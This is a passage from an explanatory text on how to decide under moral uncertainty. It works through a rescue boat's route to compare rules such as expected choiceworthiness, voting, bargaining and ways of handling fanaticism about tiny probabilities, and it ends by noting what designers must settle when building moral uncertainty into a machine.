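In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), Andrew Sepielli replies to Harman that the relevant probabilities are the ones a person's evidence supports, which may differ from her actual credences. A fanatic who is certain of a vile doctrine usually has poor evidence for it, so the rule does not excuse him. Bob's evidence presumably also supports a credence far below 0.1. This reply answers most of Harman's cases, but it makes the rule harder to follow, because people have to judge how well the evidence supports a moral theory.

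Brian Hedden adds that moral truths, unlike many facts, are accessible in principle, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, answers that these truths may be inaccessible in practice. It is unclear what more we could ask of a person who has tried hard to resolve her doubts and failed.

Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* gives an argument that does not rely on blame. An angel brings Heloise a box and truthfully tells her that opening it will have a good result. She knows from the squeal inside that it holds either an azzip or a buzzip, two invented creatures. She has 50% credence in each of two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are swapped. The angel knows which theory is true, so the box must hold an azzip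 if A is true and a buzzip if B is.

Heloise should obviously open the box, because she knows that the result will be good whichever theory is true. But suppose that A is true and we ignore her moral doubts. The chance of an azzip is one half, so opening the box is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and she should leave it shut. The calculation would be the same if a devil had brought the box and truthfully promised a bad result, so a rule based only on her factual doubts gives the same result for the angel's box and the devil's.

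The usual way of averaging over moral theories fails here too, because it values both gifts at −0.5 on each theory. Podgorski repairs it by evaluating the options on each theory with the factual probabilities that Heloise would have if she knew that theory were true. The angel's gift is then worth 1 and the devil's −2. People who ignore moral doubt cannot make this repair. Podgorski thinks their best reply is that Heloise should care about suffering and pleasure themselves, not about goodness as such, and so should be wary of both boxes. But she would then be ignoring her certain knowledge that the angel's gift is better than the devil's.

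This is a strong argument that moral beliefs sometimes matter, but it does not show how to weigh them. The repair also makes no difference in the boat case, because the designers would learn nothing about sandbanks from knowing which moral theory is true.

### Following one theory, or the option most likely to be right

The simplest way to take moral doubt into account is to act on the theory one finds most credible. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this rule, "My Favourite Theory", in 2014. Under it, the boat takes the fast channel if the designers' credence in the view that gives extra weight to killing (the killing view) is below 0.5, and the slow route if it is above 0.5. The designers never have to compare a point on one view with a point on the other. They can also explain their choice by giving their favourite theory's reasons for it.

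The rule that people should act on the moral theory they find most probable ignores their credence in every other theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.49 that the members of some animal species have moral standing. She can benefit a human very slightly by doing massive harm to these animals. Under the rule she should go ahead, which seems reckless.

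The choice also depends on how people count theories. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as the same only if the chooser is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different options. Van de Poel considers someone with a credence of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.08 in each of ten theories that emphasise duties and rights. The ten theories all favour the same option and have a combined credence of 0.8, but under the rule this person follows utilitarianism.

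Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because of the results it can produce over a series of choices. In an invented case, a rescue service leans slightly towards the equal-weight view on Monday and buys a faster engine, which is worth 1 on that view and −2 on the killing view. On Tuesday, a new argument leads it to favour the killing view, and it buys a heavy safety cage for passengers, which is worth 1 on the killing view and −2 on the equal-weight view. Each purchase follows the theory the service favours that day, but together they are worth −1 on both views, which is worse than buying nothing.

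A related rule, "My Favourite Option", adds the credences of all the theories on which an option is right and picks the option with the highest total. This solves the problem of the ten theories, because their credences count together. But the total depends on how people divide the options. Suppose theories with a combined credence of 0.6 favour the fast channel, with half of that credence in theories that favour keeping to its east side and half in theories that favour its west side. If the designers list the two sides as separate options, each gets 0.3 and the slow route wins with 0.4.

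Comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank the options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A is probably better than B, B than C, and C than A. Both rules also leave out how wrong an option might be, just as the rule "pick what is most likely to be best" left out the chance of killing Jill's patient.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

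Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the size of the possible wrong into account. If p is the designers' credence in the killing view, the two routes score:

- Fast: 4.40 × (1 − p) + 2.50 × p = 4.40 − 1.90p
- Slow: 2.96 × (1 − p) + 2.77 × p = 2.96 − 0.19p

The slow route becomes the better choice when p rises above about 0.84. Even designers who find the killing view quite likely should send the boat through the fast channel, because it is worse by only 0.27 if the killing view is true and better by 1.44 if it is false.

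The main argument for the rule is an analogy with factual uncertainty. We use the same decision theory whether we are unsure about the weather, an election or the stock market, so we would need a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. Avoiding a small chance of a grave wrong also looks like the same kind of prudence as wearing a seat belt when we don't expect to crash.

Zanetti, writing for the London School of Economics, replies that risk analysts already treat some kinds of uncertainty differently from others. For example, they distinguish chance in the world from doubt about whether their model of it is right, and moral doubt may be more like doubt about a model.

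Maximising expected choiceworthiness also leaves almost no room for optional good deeds. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, describe a person who can stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by putting her legs in its path. She is confident in common-sense morality, on which the sacrifice is admirable but optional, but has some credence in a stricter view on which it is required. Unless the two options tie, only one maximises expected choiceworthiness, and the rule requires her to choose it.

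Kaczmarek and Lloyd trace the problem to using a single number for each option. They distinguish how strongly reasons require an option from how strongly they justify it. In their example, a woman can rescue five people by sacrificing her legs, and the reasons to rescue them have a requiring strength of 5. Her right over her own body justifies keeping her legs with a strength of 10, so she may refuse. That right hardly requires her to keep them, so she may also make the sacrifice. Their alternative rule, "Expected Balance of Reasons", keeps the two strengths separate when it accounts for moral uncertainty.

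### Comparing the scales of different theories

The figure of 0.84 depends heavily on the weight of 20. If killing the passenger counts as 50, the killing view gives the fast channel 5 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.1 = −0.50 and the slow route 3 × 0.99 − 50 × 0.01 = 2.47. At equal credences, the slow route now scores higher, at 2.72 to the fast channel's 1.95.

Someone who holds the equal-weight view might object that the killing view has gained influence only because its numbers are bigger. Whether this objection is fair depends on what the numbers mean. A weight of 50 instead of 20 is a real moral difference, because a person who accepts it would give up more rescues to avoid one killing. But suppose the designers keep the weight at 20 and multiply every number on the killing view by 6. This only changes the scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so anyone who held the view would make the same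 choices. Yet the slow route's lead on that view grows from 0.27 to 1.62, which is more than 1.44, so the average now favours the slow route.

To take an average, the designers need to know how a point on one view compares with a point on the other, and neither view contains that information. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Hedden and Edward Gracely consider it insoluble, but others have tried to solve it in several ways.

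One approach is to find something whose value two theories agree on and use it as the shared unit. The boat calculation has assumed that saving a swimmer is worth 1 on both views, and that they differ only about killing. The designers could instead assume that the views agree about how bad it is to kill the passenger and differ about how much a rescue matters. They would then divide all the killing view's numbers by its weight on killing. With a weight of 50 and even credences, the fast channel would win by 2.20 to 1.50, whereas the slow route won when a rescue was the shared unit. A rescue is the more natural unit here because the killing view is based on the idea that killing is especially bad, not that rescues matter little. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that theories as different as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics may have no such unit in common.

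MacAskill and colleagues suggest that there may be a universal scale of choiceworthiness, on which every moral theory places each option. Being unsure which theory is right would then mean being unsure where an option falls on that scale. One objection is that a theory's numbers may only be a convenient way to represent its ranking of gambles, in which case their absolute size has no meaning. Van de Poel adds a practical objection, that knowing such a scale exists would not be enough to work out which numbers to assign.

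A third approach rescales each theory's scores so that theories with equal credence have equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst available options the same on every theory. With the weight at 20, the designers would divide the equal-weight view's scores by 4.40 and the killing view's by 2.77. The boat would then switch to the slow route at a credence of 0.77 in the killing view. If the harbour master forbids the boat to wait, only two options remain. After rescaling, the gap between them is 1 on both views, and the boat switches at 0.5. Removing the option to wait can therefore change the route, even though waiting was the worst option on both views. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this dependence on which options are available can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series.

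Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed giving every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. They would calculate it over all possible options, not just the available ones, so that it stays the same from one choice to the next. But there are infinitely many possible options, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind. No way of weighting them is obviously better than the others.

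The table gives the credence in the killing view at which the boat switches to the slow route. For simplicity, the variance is calculated across the boat's three options, weighted equally.

| Method | Killing counts as 20 | Killing counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, rescue as shared unit | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, passenger's death as shared unit | 0.99 | 0.96 |
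| Equal range | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Equal variance | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Three of the four methods that use the size of the scores roughly agree. The fourth, which takes the passenger's death as the shared unit, gives the killing view almost no influence.

### Asking what the chooser would want

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, avoids comparing theories by changing what the numbers measure. The usual question is how much value a theory gives an option. Makins would have the chooser ask how much she would want the option if she supposed the theory to be true. The formula is otherwise the same:

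expected desirability of A = P(T₁) × d(A, supposing T₁) + P(T₂) × d(A, supposing T₂) + …

Here P(T₁) is her credence in theory T₁, and d measures the strength of her desire. Since all the desires belong to one person, they are already on a single scale.

The method also works for theories that contain no numbers. Suppose someone is deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about his singing. The commandment against lying doesn't give the lie a score, but she can suppose that it is binding and ask how much she would then want to be honest. A theory that assigns enormous stakes to a choice doesn't have to dominate the decision, because she need not care about it in proportion to those stakes.

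In his work on conditional attitudes, Richard Bradley argues that we cannot meaningfully compare a desire under one supposition with a desire under another, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we compare options. Makins answers that we compare beliefs under different suppositions without trouble. For example, we can ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

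A drawback of the proposal is that if a person cares little about morality, every moral consideration gets a low number, and the formula provides no grounds for criticising her. Makins accepts this because he is describing how people can best pursue their own ends, not what they morally ought to do. That aim is reasonable for private choices but suits the rescue boat less well. Two designers with the same moral credences could send the boat down different routes because one cares more about avoiding killing, and neither the passenger nor the swimmers would have any reason to accept that as the basis for the decision.

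### Voting when theories only rank

Many moral theories rank options without measuring the gaps between them. Common-sense morality ranks murder as worse than lying, but doesn't specify how many times worse. MacAskill has proposed treating such theories as voters, with each vote weighted by the decision-maker's credence in the theory. Under the Borda count, an option gets one point from each theory for every option that the theory ranks below it.

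With the weight on killing at 20, the equal-weight view ranks the boat's options fast, slow, wait, and the killing view ranks them slow, fast, wait. The fast channel's total is 2 − p and the slow route's is 1 + p, so the boat switches from the fast channel to the slow route at p = 1/2. With the weight at 50, the killing view ranks waiting above the fast channel, so the fast channel's total falls to 2 − 2p and the switch comes at p = 1/3.

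The Borda count therefore partly reflects the stakes, but only through the options that happen to be ranked between the two routes. If the designers listed several more ways of waiting, the fast channel would lose a point to each of them on the killing view, while the slow route would still rank above them all. Van de Poel also doubts that voting avoids the problem of comparison. Adding Borda points assumes that a point from one theory is worth the same as a point from another.

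### Parliaments and bargains

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a person unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates debate, make deals and vote. Under simple majority voting, a theory with 51 per cent of the seats would win every time, so Bostrom had the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. This gives minorities something to trade, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

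Vote trading lets stakes count without a common scale for comparing them across theories. Suppose the boat's parliament must choose today's route and also decide whether the boat may ever tow a damaged craft with people on board. Delegates for the killing view may care little about the route, where they stand to lose only 0.27, and a great deal about towing. Delegates for the equal-weight view may have the opposite priorities. The two groups can then trade votes, and each only has to compare the two issues by its own standards.

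In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) replace the parliament with a market. They start from donors who are torn between charities and want to split their money. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good spent on deworming as on soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the two theories share a scale, she maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues would instead give each theory an imaginary representative who controls a share of the money equal to Jane's credence in it. If the representatives make no deal, 60 per cent goes to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

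The representatives make a deal only if both gain from it. Kaczmarek and colleagues pick the deal with a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two gains:

(value to 1 with the deal − value to 1 without it) × (value to 2 with the deal − value to 2 without it)

Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best deal stays the same. The representatives therefore don't need a common scale, and assigning huge stakes to a theory does not give it more influence.

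When the options cannot be split, the representatives hold lottery tickets instead of money. In one example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and the rescuer can block only one shaft against a flood. She is evenly split between a view on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe and a view on which it counts a quarter as much. Counting each giraffe as 1, blocking the giraffes' shaft is worth 10 on either view, while blocking the canaries' shaft is worth 20 on the equal view and 5 on the other. If she blocks neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive, which is worth 18 on the equal view and 9 on the other. A coin toss between the shafts would be worth an average of 15 on the equal view and 7.5 on the other, so both representatives agree to block neither.

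The boat case allows no such compromise. At even credences, a coin toss between the routes is worth 3.68 to the equal-weight representative and about 2.64 to the other. Any change in the odds helps one and hurts the other, and waiting is worse for both. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either running the lottery or taking the option most likely to win it. One of them finds it plausible to randomise over a killing, while another finds it wildly unattractive. If the boat takes the likelier option, it switches at a credence of 0.5, as it does under the favourite-theory rule. When the representatives have nothing to trade, the stakes don't affect the outcome of bargaining, so the boat switches at the same credence whether killing counts as 20 or 50.

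Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt object that the result depends on which decisions go into one bargain. They describe Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving a million dollars to homeless people and giving it to reducing extinction risk. One of her two theories slightly favours the killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The other strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless. If she bargains over both choices together, she lets the two die and funds the reduction of extinction risk, following each theory on the choice where its preference is stronger. If she bargains over them separately, she settles each choice by a coin toss.

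Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a bargain should cover every plan the person can decide on at the time. This gives a sensible limit for people, who cannot plan the rest of their lives in one sitting. It is less helpful for a machine, whose designers can fix a policy for thousands of rescues at once and would still have to decide how many to include.

### Doubt about the method

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of theory. Van de Poel applies several methods to one invented decision about a pandemic lockdown. The government's credence is 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory of social justice that protects the most vulnerable, and 0.2 in a libertarian theory. Under utilitarianism, no lockdown scores 30, a partial lockdown 50 and a full lockdown 20. The same options score 10, 20 and 50 under the social justice theory, and 60, 5 and 0 under the libertarian theory.

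| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Full lockdown |
| Borda count | Partial lockdown |
| Favourite theory | Full lockdown |
| Favourite option, comparing pairs | Partial lockdown |
| Favourite option, most likely to be permissible | None or full |
| Maximin across theories | No lockdown |

Zanetti suggests treating the methods as scientists treat rival models, none of which is exactly right, and choosing an option that does well enough under a reasonable selection of them. If killing counts as 20 and the designers' credence in the killing view is below one half, every method in the earlier table favours the fast channel, so this approach works for the boat. It helps much less with the lockdown.

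The designers could also assign credences to the methods and average over those, but they may then doubt whether averaging is the right way to combine methods, and so on without end. Sepielli (2018) considers this regress one of the most serious worries about the project, and Weatherson thinks it is fatal. Sepielli has argued that accounting for more of our doubts can still be better than accounting for fewer, even if we can never account for them all.

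Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that the regress can end by itself under moderately strong assumptions. Suppose one method puts the fast channel ahead by 1.0 and another puts it behind by 0.2. The designers are unsure whether to weight the methods equally or to give the first 0.3 and the second 0.7. The fast channel leads by 0.4 with equal weights and by 0.16 with the others, so no further averaging of these two results can change the route. The example assumes that the methods' scores share a scale, which is as hard to justify for methods as it is for moral theories.

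Van de Poel thinks it is a mistake to look for a formula at all. In his view, a government that imposes risks on people owes them its reasons, and citizens could not assess a reason such as "this option had the highest expected choiceworthiness". He also denies that only one moral theory can be right, since different theories may each describe reasons that matter. He wants decision-makers to deliberate about all these reasons together, imagine how each choice might turn out, and try to avoid outcomes that would be unacceptable on any credible theory.

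Deliberation can also improve the list of options, which none of the formulas does. The boat's designers disagree about how bad it would be to kill a passenger who never agreed to the risk. They could program the boat to ask passengers for consent before they board, or to let them off at a buoy on the way. But van de Poel gives no procedure for when people deliberate and still disagree. There is also no time for discussion once five people are in the water, so the designers would have to deliberate beforehand and give the boat a rule.

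## Handling small probabilities of extreme outcomes

When someone maximises expected choiceworthiness, a moral theory she thinks is almost certainly false can determine her choice if the stakes under that theory are high enough.

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) gives the example of a chooser with a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate moral theory and 0.00001 in an extreme one. The first option is worth 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the extreme one. The second is worth 5 on the moderate theory and 1,000,000 on the extreme one.

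- First option: 0.99999 × 10 + 0.00001 × 5 ≈ 10
- Second option: 0.99999 × 5 + 0.00001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 15

She should take the second option, although she is 99.999 per cent sure that the first is better.

Doubt about facts can have the same effect. In Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", a stranger asks someone for her wallet and promises to produce an enormous amount of good in return. She thinks he is almost certainly lying. But if she maximises expected value, and her probability that he is honest doesn't fall as his promise grows, he can always name a benefit large enough to make her hand it over.

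A decision rule is fanatical if, for any sure, finite good and any probability above zero, however small, it ranks a gamble with that probability of a large enough finite gain, and nothing otherwise, above the sure good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a matching condition for losses, under which the chooser would accept any sure, finite loss to avoid a tiny probability of a large enough one. Maximising expected value is fanatical in both ways if value has no upper or lower limit.

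Suppose a sunken tanker of poisonous gas lies beside the rescue boat's fast channel. If the boat's wake ruptured it, the gas would kill 100,000 people in the harbour town. Each death counts as 1 on the equal-weight view and 20 on the killing view, so with equal credence in the two views, the disaster is worth −1,050,000. The fast channel scores 0.585 higher than the slow route, so a rupture probability of about one in 1.8 million is enough to reverse the choice.

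The designers can check b, the probability of a blocked channel, against a log of past trips. They can't use the log to tell whether the probability of a rupture is one in a million or one in a billion, because they would expect no ruptures in it either way. The choice now depends on the rupture probability, which is the part of the model they are least able to check.

### When the model itself may be wrong

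Suppose an engineer's report puts the probability of a rupture at one in a billion. At that probability, the tanker lowers the fast channel's score by only 0.001. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the designers should not take such a figure at face value. It is the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may be flawed:

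P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would then have a probability of one in a thousand, this gives:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. The fast channel's score falls by 1.05 to 2.40, so the boat should take the slow route.

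Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals' papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, so assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic. An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

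Particle colliders are the main test case. One analysis estimated a probability of less than two in a billion per year that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would leave a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival of natural collisions as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any single argument is unlikely to be reliable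 enough to support a number that low.

This doesn't show that every conceivable disaster has a probability of at least one in a million. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest number to estimate, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it is for colliders. If that chance were one in 10,000 for the tanker, the fast channel would lose only 0.105 and stay ahead. The correction makes almost no difference to moderate probabilities. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, an estimate of 0.10 for b stays between 0.0999 and 0.1009.

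A second, fully independent argument can reduce the doubt. If it also supports an estimate of one in a billion and also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. The overall probability of a rupture then falls to about two in a billion.

Some objected that the argument would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the expected losses balance. The tanker is different because there is a mechanism, and only one of the routes is exposed to it. *Probing the Improbable* also applies to risks that are low but not tiny, where the worry about Pascal's mugging has less force. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI, where the claimed probabilities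 of disaster are far from tiny.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The obvious way to avoid fanaticism is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But nobody has a good reason to set the threshold at one in 500,000 instead of one in two million. If the probability of a rupture is one in a million, that choice would determine the boat's route, because only the higher threshold would let us ignore the rupture.

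The result also depends on how the designers divide up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000, and the tanker rusts until the probability of a rupture is one in 50,000. The designers must now take a rupture into account. But if they list a rupture in a north, south, east or west wind as four equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of one in 200,000, and they may ignore all four.

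Small risks add up over repeated trips. If boats pass the tanker a million times, with a one in a million chance of a rupture each time, the probability of at least one rupture is about 63 per cent. A service that ignores the risk on each trip will probably destroy the town. It could apply the threshold to its whole policy instead, but it would then have to decide how many trips count as one policy.

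Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, construct a version that avoids the problem of dividing outcomes. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Its results near the threshold are still bizarre. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a minutely larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one good life. And if the threshold is 0.00001, then whatever the sure good, the rule still prefers a 0.000011 probability of some huge gain, which is hardly less fanatical.

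Nicholas Smith defends ignoring small probabilities on practical grounds. People can't calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must allow some margin of error. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) replies that the new rule would need a margin of its own. If people may ignore probabilities below the margin, they may also ignore those below twice the margin, then three times, and eventually every probability up to 1.

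### Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be

Another approach is to put upper and lower limits on value. Baker illustrates this by converting each score x to U(x) = 100 × tanh(x ÷ 100), which stays close to x for small scores but never goes above 100 or below −100. In his example, the first option is then worth 9.97 and the second about 5, so the extreme theory no longer determines the choice. In the boat example, everyday scores barely change, and the tanker can lower the fast channel's score by only about 0.0001.

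Bounded scores barely distinguish between outcomes near the limits. If each death counts as 1 before bounding, killing 300 people scores −99.5 and killing 100,000 scores −100. Suppose a boat must either kill 300 people for certain or take a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of killing 100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of killing nobody. The boat takes the gamble because its expected score is −99, which is better than −99.5.

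Near its ceiling, the function makes people extremely cautious. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first pays 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second pays 10⁸⁰ years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the ceiling, the extra second outweighs all the extra years, so the first bet is better.

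A limit can even favour an option that is worse for each person. In a case adapted from one in the Stanford Encyclopedia, 1,000 people need help. One option gives a benefit of 1 to one of them, picked at random. The other has a one in 1,000 chance of giving everyone a benefit of 1.1, and otherwise gives nothing. Each person has a one in 1,000 chance of benefiting under either option, but would gain more under the second. Yet if the designers apply Baker's function to the total benefit, the first option scores about 1 and the second about 0.1.

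Someone who sides with the 1,000 people here should say the same about a billion people and a one in a billion chance. This leads to a weak form of fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of a huge benefit is sometimes better than a small, certain one. The argument needs further premises to reach full fanaticism, in which such a chance can be better than any certain good.

### Being averse to risk

In Lara Buchak's theory, a chooser who dislikes risk can still be fanatical. The chooser adjusts probabilities to reflect that dislike, in one of Buchak's examples by squaring the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so a one in 100,000 chance of a gain counts as one in ten billion. This makes the first option better in Baker's example, but the second would be better again if it were worth 100 billion on the extreme theory instead of a million.

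For disasters, this kind of risk aversion makes the problem worse. Squaring the 0.999999 probability of no rupture gives about 0.999998, so a one in a million chance of a rupture counts as about two in a million. Maximin applied to outcomes goes further, since it ignores probabilities altogether.

### Why moral uncertainty makes escape harder

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that the best solution to fanaticism under factual uncertainty will probably also work under moral uncertainty. Baker doubts this because, although people may be able to limit their own utility, they can't impose a limit on every moral theory they find credible. Under total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before, so total value has no upper limit.

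Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result by adapting a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each theory ranks options by expected utility, that the chooser does too, and that she follows the theories whenever they agree. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … (with every weight above zero)

If any of the theories has no upper limit on utility, the sum across theories has no upper limit either. Anyone with nonzero credence in a fanatical theory must therefore be fanatical too.

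A chooser could stop an extreme theory from dominating her decision by limiting the combined choiceworthiness scores, as Baker's function does. But Baker argues that she should then be uncertain about that rule as well. In his example, the rule without a limit favours the second option by 5, and the rule with a limit favours the first by about as much. If the extreme theory's stakes rise, the margin under the rule without a limit grows, while the margin under the other rule hardly changes. If she weighs the two rules by what is at stake on each, the extreme theory will dominate again. The only way Baker leaves to avoid this is to deny that uncertainty about the right decision rule should affect what people do.

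Other philosophers would let people disregard anything they *know* to be false. This may justify ignoring the mugger, but Baker thinks that nobody knows every high-stakes moral theory to be false. Some theories forbid murder absolutely, and they can naturally be read as making murder infinitely bad. Amplified theories give the same verdicts as a familiar theory, for the same reasons, but multiply all its stakes by, say, a trillion. Since a theory and its amplified copy agree about every case, it is hard to find evidence against only one of them.

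Normalisation, which rescales theories to give them equal influence, stops extreme theories from dominating the decision. Baker objects that it also removes differences in stakes that ought to matter. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that tells people to take it easy. Normalisation would give Dudeism's case for going bowling the same weight as Singer's case for saving lives.

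Baker concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness looks much less plausible when compared with rivals that avoid fanaticism. He makes a good case against the proposed ways of keeping it from being fanatical, but the comparison favours the rivals less than he suggests. Following one's favourite theory, for example, avoids fanaticism by ignoring the stakes altogether, and Baker criticises normalisation for ignoring them too.

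### The case for accepting fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas describe someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years at 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability only slightly, so each looks worth accepting. She dies that night, after 50,000 trades have left her with a ticket that has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

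Anyone who thinks she should have stopped must either reject one of the trades, however large the prize, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse. Beckstead and Thomas find both positions hard to believe, as well as the view that she was right to continue, and endorse none of the three. They show that rejecting such trades has odd consequences. For instance, if the total value of the world has a ceiling, the value of helping people now can depend on how well things went in distant galaxies long ago.

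Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism. He admits that his own intuitions are against it, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

One argument for fanaticism assumes that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when all the values in both are multiplied by the same amount. People who reject fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept sudden jumps in their rankings. At such a jump, a chance of an astronomical prize is no better than a higher chance of a trivial one, however small the difference in probability. The principle is plausible for lives saved, if each life counts the same, but anyone who thinks value has an upper limit has already given it up.

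In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that fully satisfying our intuitions against fanaticism would conflict with three plausible principles: rankings should not be circular, they should respect a minimal form of dominance, and any outcome could be made better or worse. An argument from this conflict to fanaticism needs further premises and supports only a weak version of it.

### The case against

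The main objection uses the St Petersburg gamble, which has a one in two chance of paying 2, a one in four chance of paying 4, a one in eight chance of paying 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value must therefore prefer the gamble to any prize she could win from it. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some very plausible assumptions, every fanatical rule leads to a gamble like this, whether or not it uses expected value.

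Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs worked out the consequences in 2021. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for the gamble. Whatever she wins, once she sees the result she would give up a little to exchange her prize for a fresh ticket. She can foresee this, so she has a reason to pay not to learn the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, fanatics will sometimes pay to avoid information, and will sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another they could have made. People often defend expected utility on the grounds that it prevents such behaviour. This is a serious problem for fanaticism as a general theory, though it arises only in gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.

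Fanatics also have trouble with infinite value. If they prefer a tiny chance of a large enough finite gain to any sure good, they must also prefer the same chance of an infinite gain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is unattainable. They could build a utopia, but if they were fanatics they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value, and would keep looking until they were completely certain that there wasn't one.

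The boat's designers can proceed without settling this dispute because the size of the harm from the tanker is known. They need to know only whether the probability of a rupture is above or below one in 1.8 million. If a second, independent analysis lowers the overall probability to two in a billion, the tanker reduces the fast channel's score by about 0.002, and the boat can take that channel.

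## Building moral uncertainty into a machine

The rescue boat's designers can debate killing and rescuing before the launch, but the boat's software needs rules it can compute. Someone has to choose the moral theories, give each a credence, turn every prohibition into a number or a limit, and decide how much risk the boat should take.

### What the programmer has to settle

The credences can come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected, as Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) suggest in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that a survey only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, because someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. For example, a survey of past passengers would probably give the killing view a higher credence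 than a survey of people who swim off that coast.

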